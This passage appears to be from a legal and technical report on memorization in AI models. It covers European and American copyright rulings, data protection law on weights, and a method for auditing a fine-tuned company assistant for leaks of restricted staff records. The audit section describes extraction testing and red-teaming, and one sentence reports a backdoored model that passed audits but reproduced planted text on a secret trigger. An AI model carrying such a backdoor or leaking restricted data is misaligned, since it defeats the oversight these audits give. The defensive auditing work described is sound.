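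Neither ruling is final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025 (MME, 2026), and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court. Getty obtained permission the same month to appeal on whether a model can be an infringing copy.

The Munich court has also applied its reasoning to music, in a case that GEMA brought against Suno, a company whose model generates songs. According to Conventus Law, GEMA gave the model only the lyrics, a style and a title, with nothing about the melody or harmony, and repeated each request between 4 and 176 times. A tune that appears on the first attempt is stronger evidence of memorization than one that appears once in 176, because a simple melody is more likely to turn up by chance over many attempts.

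### The American cases lacked the evidence

In June 2025 two federal judges in California decided that training language models on books was fair use, an American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Neither judge decided whether it is also fair use for a model to recite a book, because the authors who sued had no evidence that the models did this to any great extent.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup assumed, as the authors claimed, that the trained models retained compressed copies of their books, and he still ruled that the training was lawful. The authors did not claim that Claude had given users infringing copies, and Anthropic had put filters between the model and its users. Alsup wrote that the case would have been different if the answers had infringed. He did not excuse Anthropic for building a library of pirated books, and the company settled that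 claim for $1.5 billion. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026) dates the settlement's final approval to July 2026.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, by contrast, tests designed to make Meta's Llama models recite their training data produced no more than 50 words from any of the authors' books. Judge Vince Chhabria concluded that this was too little to matter. He also stressed that the authors had offered almost no evidence of harm to the market for their books, and that other plaintiffs might present stronger evidence.

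Later measurements of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* fit the finding, since Llama 3.1 70B had memorized less than 1% of it. The same model had memorized nearly all of the first Harry Potter book, but J.K. Rowling was not a plaintiff. A ruling on one group of authors is therefore weak evidence about others whose works the same model trained on.

*Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* matters most to legal publishers. ROSS trained a legal search tool on Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries that editors write for each point in a court opinion. The trial court held in 2025 that this was not fair use, mainly because ROSS was building a substitute for Westlaw. The Rio Times reports that the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit also ruled against ROSS on September 29, 2026, and distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI.

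ROSS's tool pointed users to existing court opinions rather than writing answers. Training can therefore infringe even if the product never shows the copied text, at least when the product competes with the source. A law firm that fine-tunes its assistant on a licensed database should check that its licence covers training, even if the assistant doesn't quote the database.

No American court has yet decided whether a model that can recite a work is a copy of it. The combined lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft could raise the question, since several of the claims concern the models' answers. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Authors Alliance, November 2026) describes those cases as still pending.

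### The Advocate General on training and retrieval

*Like Company v Google* is the first case on generative AI before the EU's Court of Justice. Like Company runs free Hungarian news sites that earn money from advertising. It claims that Google's chatbot, first called Bard and now Gemini, infringed a special right that press publishers have over the online use of their articles. On November 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave his opinion, which advises the judges before they decide but doesn't bind them.

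Szpunar treats training and retrieval separately. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026), he advises the judges not to answer the questions about training, because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles and because training is not an "online use" of them. He adds, for completeness, that the exception for text and data mining generally permits training on protected works.

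Cornelißen explains that this permission doesn't let a developer take text from obvious pirate sites or get around technical barriers, and that the developer has to respect a machine-readable opt-out. Szpunar accepts robots.txt as such an opt-out, and even a site's terms of use if current crawlers can reliably interpret them.

Retrieval is an online use, so the publishers' right applies. Whether a chatbot infringes the right to control copying then depends on how it accessed the article and what it does with the text. Bypassing a paywall or a block on crawlers is unlawful. An answer may repeat the article's facts, but it may not follow the wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. If answers systematically copy the wording this closely, the chatbot also infringes the publisher's right to decide who makes the article available to the public.

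The provider is responsible if such copying is part of its business model or if it hasn't taken credible and effective steps to prevent it. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that Szpunar also rejected Google's argument that publishers implicitly agree to this use by making their articles free. Paraphrasing an article doesn't automatically make an answer lawful.

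Like Company's own example probably fails the test. One of its sites had reported that a singer named Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. When a user asked for a summary, Gemini described a pool that the article never mentioned, 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, which would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water. An answer with so much invented detail can hardly have copied the article's expression.

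The opinion gives publishers a fairly clear rule for retrieval, but the rule is hard to apply to answers from memory. When a model reproduces an article from its weights, it doesn't fetch anything or bypass a paywall at that moment. The publisher would have to rely on how the developer obtained the text for training, or on ordinary copyright, as GEMA did. The case may not settle this because Like Company didn't claim copyright in its articles.

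The opinion also doesn't clearly resolve the conflict with the Munich ruling. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, discusses the trained model in the part on hypothetical matters and warns that some of his views there are provisional. In its commentary *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), the digital policy group Open Future interprets the Munich ruling as allowing training under the mining exception as long as the model doesn't memorize. On that reading, the opinion and the ruling agree about most training and may differ only about memorized works.

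The directive offers some support for treating them differently. It lets people keep copies only as long as they need them for text and data mining. If weights hold a copy of a song, that copy lasts as long as the model stays in use, which could be years after training ends.

The opinion has critics outside copyright law too. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 assumptions about markets in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. The most important is that publishers can bargain with AI companies, which he says no competition authority has found. This matters for licensing because a right to refuse is of little use to a small news site if refusing means disappearing from the service its readers use. Before the opinion, the European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, had raised an opposing concern with the court, warning that unclear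 legal categories for a fast-changing technology could deprive society of some of the technology's benefits.

### How easily must the text come out?

Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, try to predict how American courts will decide whether a model's weights are a copy of the works it has memorized. Existing law offers little help because judges have never had to consider a stored object that may or may not produce a copy when used. Lemley and Cooper expect a functional test, in which the weights count as a copy of a work only if extracting its text is "straightforward".

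This is narrower than Cooper and Grimmelmann's 2024 view that a model is a copy of any work it has memorized, however hard the text is to extract. A. Feder Cooper is an author of both articles, but they address somewhat different questions. The earlier one interprets the legal definition of a copy, and the later one predicts where courts will draw the line.

The two approaches give very different results for *The Da Vinci Code*. Under the earlier view, the 68.5% of the novel that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized would count as present in the model. The functional test would reduce that to at most the 12.3% that was likely to appear in the model's output within 100,000 attempts per passage, and probably far less, since few people would call that many attempts straightforward.

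The functional test could explain both European results. Simple requests produced the lyrics, while Getty had no comparable evidence for its pictures. Under this test, the same weights would be a copy of one book and not of another, which fits the measurements. A publisher could no longer win just by showing that a developer trained on its archive, and a low average extraction rate wouldn't be enough to clear the developer.

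But the test has some odd consequences. If somebody publishes a better extraction method, weights that were not a copy of a work could become one without changing. A customer who fine-tunes a vendor's model on an unrelated task might also turn it into a copy of a novel the customer never supplied. Courts would also have to decide whether extraction must be "straightforward" for a user of a filtered chatbot or for an engineer who has the weights.

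Lemley and Cooper call the result unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law. Lemley has represented the defendants in both *Kadrey* and *Bartz*, although he had no clients in this area when they published. Their prediction still seems reasonable, because the judges so far have paid close attention to the models' outputs.

### Personal data in the weights

Copyright would do little to protect the people named in Bob's company's files. If the assistant tells Bob what a colleague earns, it discloses a fact, and copyright doesn't protect facts. European data protection law does cover the disclosure, because a salary linked to a named person is personal data however it is worded.

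Regulators have disagreed about whether a model's weights contain personal data. In July 2024 the data protection authority in Hamburg argued that a language model stores only fragments of words and the relations between them, so keeping a model on a server doesn't involve processing personal data. A person's data protection rights would then apply to the system's inputs and outputs, but not to the model.

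The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, took a stricter position in its *Opinion 28/2024* that December. It held that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and that regulators have to judge each case. A model counts as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely:

- someone extracts personal data about the people in the training set from the model
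- someone obtains such data through ordinary questions, whether or not they meant to

Regulators have to consider every extraction method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. How a company releases its model therefore matters, because someone who downloads the weights can extract more than an employee like Bob, who can only ask questions.

Like Lemley and Cooper's test, the Board's depends on how easily information comes out, but it is much easier to fail. A few digits may be enough, and the wording doesn't matter. In the Enron experiment, fine-tuned models completed a third or more of the phone numbers they had seen in only one email. A company that fine-tunes on its staff files would struggle to argue that such a result was very unlikely. It would also be responsible for the data, even if it started from a vendor's anonymous model.

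If the model holds personal data, people can ask the company to erase theirs. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives them this right in certain situations, such as when the company no longer needs the data for its original purpose or never had a lawful reason to use it. The company normally has one month to respond, or three for complicated requests. It must also tell anyone it gave the data to about the erasure, unless that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. A company that had passed its fine-tuned model to a subsidiary might have to tell the subsidiary.

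Suppose a former colleague of Bob's asks the company to erase her pay records. Tax law may require the company to keep them for several years, so it can refuse to delete them from the payroll system. That reason doesn't cover the copy in the assistant's weights, because the company doesn't need the model to meet its tax obligations. It might therefore have to remove her pay records from the model even though it must keep them in its files.

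How the company should do this is less settled. France's regulator, the CNIL, advised in 2025 that a developer should retrain the model where that is possible and proportionate, and otherwise use measures such as output filters. This is a practical compromise because unlearning is unreliable, but a filter leaves the data in the weights. Relying on a filter is easier to defend for a huge pre-trained model than for a small adapter that the company could retrain in an afternoon.

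Regulators can go further if a company had no lawful basis for training on the data. The Board's opinion lists fines and erasure of the part of the training data that was used unlawfully. Where that isn't enough, a regulator may order the company to erase the whole dataset or the model, if this is proportionate. A company that kept each department's files in a separate adapter would lose much less from such an order than one that trained a single model on everything.

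## How can an organisation test its own system for this leak?

A company that trains a model on staff records may have to show a regulator that nobody is likely to get those records out of it. The company also needs to know whether an employee such as Bob can do so. Suppose Bob's company is about to fine-tune its assistant on internal files, including the pay policy, and wants to audit the result. The audit starts before training, because the auditor writes some of the most useful test documents, and these have to be in the training data.

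### Step one: plant marked texts

*The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test for memorization in which an auditor adds invented texts, known as canaries, to the training data. Each canary contains a mark, such as a code number, that the auditor picked at random from a known set. If the trained model consistently gives the chosen marks a higher probability than the others in the set, it has memorized them.

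At Bob's company, the auditor could write memos about made-up projects and give each a budget code from a list of 1,024. After training, the auditor takes the sentence "The budget code for Project Heron is", computes the probability of each code coming next, and ranks the codes from most to least likely. The score is called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible marks) − log₂(rank of the true mark)

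| Rank of the true code | Calculation | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 − 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 − 2 | 8 |
| 512 | 10 − 9 | 1 |
| 1,024 | 10 − 10 | 0 |

An exposure of 8 means the true code ranks in the top 1/256 of the list. Jagielski (2023) calculates in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* that if a model has memorized nothing, chance still produces a median exposure of 1 and a mean of about 1.44, and a quarter of canaries score 2 or more.

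High exposure also doesn't mean the model will output the mark. One of Carlini and colleagues' canaries was "The random number is 281265017". It ranked first among a billion possible numbers, yet the model's most likely next digit after "The random number is" was 0, so greedy decoding would have got the first digit wrong. The auditor should therefore also ask the assistant for each code and count how often it appears.

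The test can be small. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026) describes planting ten copies each of 20 invented network identifiers among 3,000 real records, then ranking each identifier against 100 similar ones. By contrast, Carlini and colleagues tested Google's Smart Compose, which completes sentences in emails and was trained on billions of word sequences. Even a canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10, and they couldn't extract it. A company that fine-tunes on a few thousand files can't expect a canary to be diluted that much.

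### How well do planted texts predict real leaks?

Even among canaries, exposure is only a rough guide to which planted details a model will reveal. Noor and colleagues compared details that their models revealed with details that they didn't, and the revealed detail had the higher exposure in about 69% of pairs. For a recent membership inference score, the figure was 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

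The format of the training examples can matter more than the number of copies. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model to classify bank customers' queries and planted four-digit codes in some of the training replies. When the input hid the code, median exposure reached the maximum of 13.29 by 16 appearances. When the input showed the code, median exposure was still below 1.2 after 64 appearances. In the second case, the model had learned to copy the code from its input, and when the researchers put a different code there, it returned the new one every time.

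If a company trains a model on its assistant's conversation logs, the format of those logs probably matters. If the logs keep the retrieved pay policy in the input, the model may mostly learn to copy figures from passages. If engineers remove the passages to save space, the model has to learn the figures themselves. The auditor should plant codes in whichever format the company uses, then test with the code visible, hidden and swapped, as Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend.

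Canaries also affect one another. In the same study, canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when every canary appeared four times, but 13.29 when the training set also contained canaries repeated more often or less often. Canaries seen later in training were memorized more strongly when the learning rate (the size of each training step) stayed constant, and less strongly when it declined towards the end.

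Canaries may well leak more easily than real documents. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Google researchers had a model write slightly odd office emails to use as canaries, and compared them with real Enron emails planted in the same way. The invented emails were easier to detect and reconstruct. *Train Once, Answer All* reports that specially designed canaries were detectable after one appearance, while a standard test on ordinary text found nothing. But canaries made of random strings could make a small fine-tuned adapter look safer than it is, because the Google team found that models fine-tuned with such adapters memorized random tokens less readily than text resembling the models' own writing.

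The best canaries for Bob's company are therefore believable memos that contain random codes. Some should have one copy in the training data and others five or twenty, to imitate documents with few or many drafts. The auditor should write twice as many memos as needed and leave a random half out of training as a control. The auditor should also put the planted memos in the document store, with restrictive ACLs, for use in the next step.

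The test results are most useful for comparing training methods. Carlini and colleagues found two methods that gave a model nearly the same accuracy but very different exposure. The test results don't give a leak rate for the pay policy. Schwarzschild and colleagues say their own measurements can't be converted into the risk for real private records.

### Step two: ask the same questions in four conditions

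The auditor now needs questions whose answers appear only in restricted documents, both real and planted. Someone should search everything Bob is allowed to read for each answer and drop any question he could answer legitimately.

The auditor asks each question through a cleared account, through an account with Bob's permissions, to the fine-tuned model with retrieval off, and to the base model (the vendor's model before fine-tuning), also without retrieval. An invented case with 200 questions might come out like this:

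| Condition | Correct answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared user | 180 | 90% |
| Uncleared user | 46 | 23% |
| Fine-tuned model, retrieval off | 44 | 22% |
| Base model, retrieval off | 12 | 6% |

The base model never trained on the company's files, so its 12 correct answers come from guesses or public knowledge. After fine-tuning, the model answers 44 correctly with no documents in its context, so the 32 extra answers probably come from its weights. Turning on retrieval with Bob's permissions adds only two more. A much larger increase, to 120 for example, would have been a reason to look for a broken permission check in the retrieval layer.

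The cleared user got 134 more answers than the uncleared user, so clearance makes a large difference. But an auditor who measured only this access advantage would miss the leak from the model's weights.

With 200 questions, chance alone can move these numbers. If the auditor treats the runs as separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of fine-tuning is about 9 to 23 percentage points, so the leak from the weights is real. The interval for the effect of retrieval is about −7 to 9 points, so a modest leak is possible. Retrieved passages can also suppress memorized text, so the system might have hidden ten memorized answers while leaking twelve others. The auditor can settle this by using the logs to check whether each of the uncleared account's 46 correct answers appeared anywhere in the model's input, as Khaderi and colleagues did for email addresses.

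With retrieval off, a model instructed to answer only from retrieved passages may refuse every question and appear to have memorized nothing. The auditor should remove that instruction for both models, then run the fine-tuned model again with it restored to see how much it reduces leakage.

The base model is a convenient but imperfect control. Fine-tuning on permitted files can teach a model how the company sets pay, which would improve its guesses about the restricted bands. A fairer control is a copy fine-tuned on everything except the restricted documents, which for a small adapter takes only one more training run. The base model is still worth testing because it can expose a canary that was already in the pre-training data, which *ContextLeak* (2025) warns will cause false alarms.

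### Step three: test the settings people will use

A single question in a new session is an easy test to pass, so the auditor should also run multi-turn conversations with the history kept. Retained history can undo much of retrieval's protective effect. The tests should use the exact quantized model the company deploys, because rounding the model's weights can bring back text that unlearning had suppressed.

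Each question also needs several attempts. The control model must get the same number, or lucky guesses will look like leaks. If a model has a 6% chance of guessing an answer, ten attempts give it a 46% chance of being right at least once.

Maricato (2026) argues in *Leak It* for reporting results document by document. An average leak rate of 1% could mean that every document comes out once in a hundred attempts, or that one document in a hundred comes out every time, and the company would respond very differently to each. Maricato also found that identifiers leaked about three times as strongly from code as from prose, so an archive that contains software should have separate figures for it. Sixteen tokens of the original text were enough to extract material, and changing the sampling settings made little difference. The auditor can therefore use short openings and the assistant's normal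 settings, and put the effort into more attempts.

Software that looks for matching wording will miss a paraphrased leak. Before the test, the auditor should list the facts in each restricted document and decide what counts as disclosing them. If a document gives a pay range of £52,000 to £61,000, an answer of "low fifties to about sixty" should probably count. A language model can grade most answers against this list, and a person can check a sample.

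The test should include indirect questions and questions in other languages. Liu and colleagues describe a filter that blocked extraction prompts in English but let through 7.5% of the leakage in Arabic and 17.5% in Swahili.

### Step four: work out what a clean result means

Suppose the company retrains its model without the restricted files and repeats the audit with 1,000 questions. This time it finds no leaks, meaning no correct answers beyond those the control model can give. If the true leak rate per question is p, the chance of seeing no leaks in n independent questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

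p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 1,000 questions, p is just under 0.3%. The company can be 95% confident that the leak rate is below that, but only for questions like the ones it asked. If 2,000 employees each asked one such question, a rate of 0.3% would still produce about six leaks.

The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. Twenty rewordings of each of 50 questions make 1,000 probes, but if rewordings of the same question tend to succeed or fail together, the limit is closer to 6%. In their test of private training, Noor and colleagues recorded no successes in 9,600 extraction attempts, which would put the rate below 0.03% if the attempts were independent. But they used the same 800 secrets in three training runs of each of four models, so if success depends mostly on the secret, the limit is nearer 0.4%.

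A more serious problem is that Bob doesn't choose his questions at random. If only the pay policy leaks from an archive of 10,000 restricted documents, but it leaks every time, an auditor who tests 1,000 documents at random has a 90% chance of missing it. Bob asks about pay straight away. He can also use each reply to choose his next question. In Liu and colleagues' experiment on retrieved text, an attacker who could adapt three questions recovered nearly half of the hidden facts from one model.

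The company should test every document that has many copies or would do serious harm if disclosed, instead of relying on a sample. It should also give a skilled tester an uncleared account and a few days to try to get the pay policy by any means an employee could use. This test gives no confidence interval, but it is closer to what Bob would do.

The auditor also has to show that the questions can find a leak when there is one. Liu and colleagues mention an attempt to reconstruct clinical notes from a search index in which the attack scored only 0.009 out of 1 against the unprotected system, so a low score against the protected system was no evidence that the protection worked. The auditor can check the questions with a few canaries that have 50 copies each. If the questions can't extract those canaries from a model that received ordinary fine-tuning, they are too weak to rule out a leak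 of the pay policy.

Passing a test based only on probabilities is even weaker evidence. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* describes a model that passed the usual loss-based audits but reproduced a planted text when given a secret trigger. This requires deliberate sabotage by someone who controls the training, so it's mainly a concern for a company that outsources its fine-tuning.

For a model trained with differential privacy, canaries can disprove a guarantee but can't confirm one. Jagielski shows that if each canary appears once,

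ε ≥ ln 2 × (median exposure − 1)

before allowing for sampling error. A median exposure of 8 implies an ε of at least 4.9, so a supplier who promised an ε of 2 has probably made a mistake. A median of 1 gives no upper limit on ε. The Google researchers likewise call a clean audit necessary but often insufficient, and recommend formal privacy methods as well.

### What does official guidance ask for?

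OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security guidance, ranks the main risks to applications built on language models. Its 2026 list puts sensitive information disclosure second, behind prompt injection (hidden or malicious instructions that change a model's behaviour), according to *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, from SC Media. OWASP (2026) links each risk to other security frameworks, including those of the US standards agency NIST. OWASP's previous entry on this risk, *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure*, notes that it affects both the model and the application around it. The four conditions help a company tell which of the two is leaking.

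OWASP also publishes a testing guide with a procedure for membership inference. The procedure is useful for checking a vendor's model, but a company that did its own fine-tuning already knows which files it used and needs to find out what users can extract. OWASP's *AI security testing* lists several automated tools that can help with this and cautions that each covers only some of the threats.

NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (2024) is closer to what Bob's company needs. It suggests red-teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would, to see whether it outputs training data or reveals confidential information. The profile leaves the organisation to choose the questions, controls and pass mark.

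Providers' documentation on fine-tuned models mostly covers how they keep customers separate. OpenAI and Microsoft, for example, tell business customers that they don't use a customer's fine-tuning data to train models for others, and that other customers can't use the resulting model. These commitments protect a company from outsiders, but they don't stop an employee from using the company's shared model to extract human resources files that the employee isn't allowed to read. The company has to test for that leak itself, with its own accounts and documents, and repeat the test after each round of fine-tuning.
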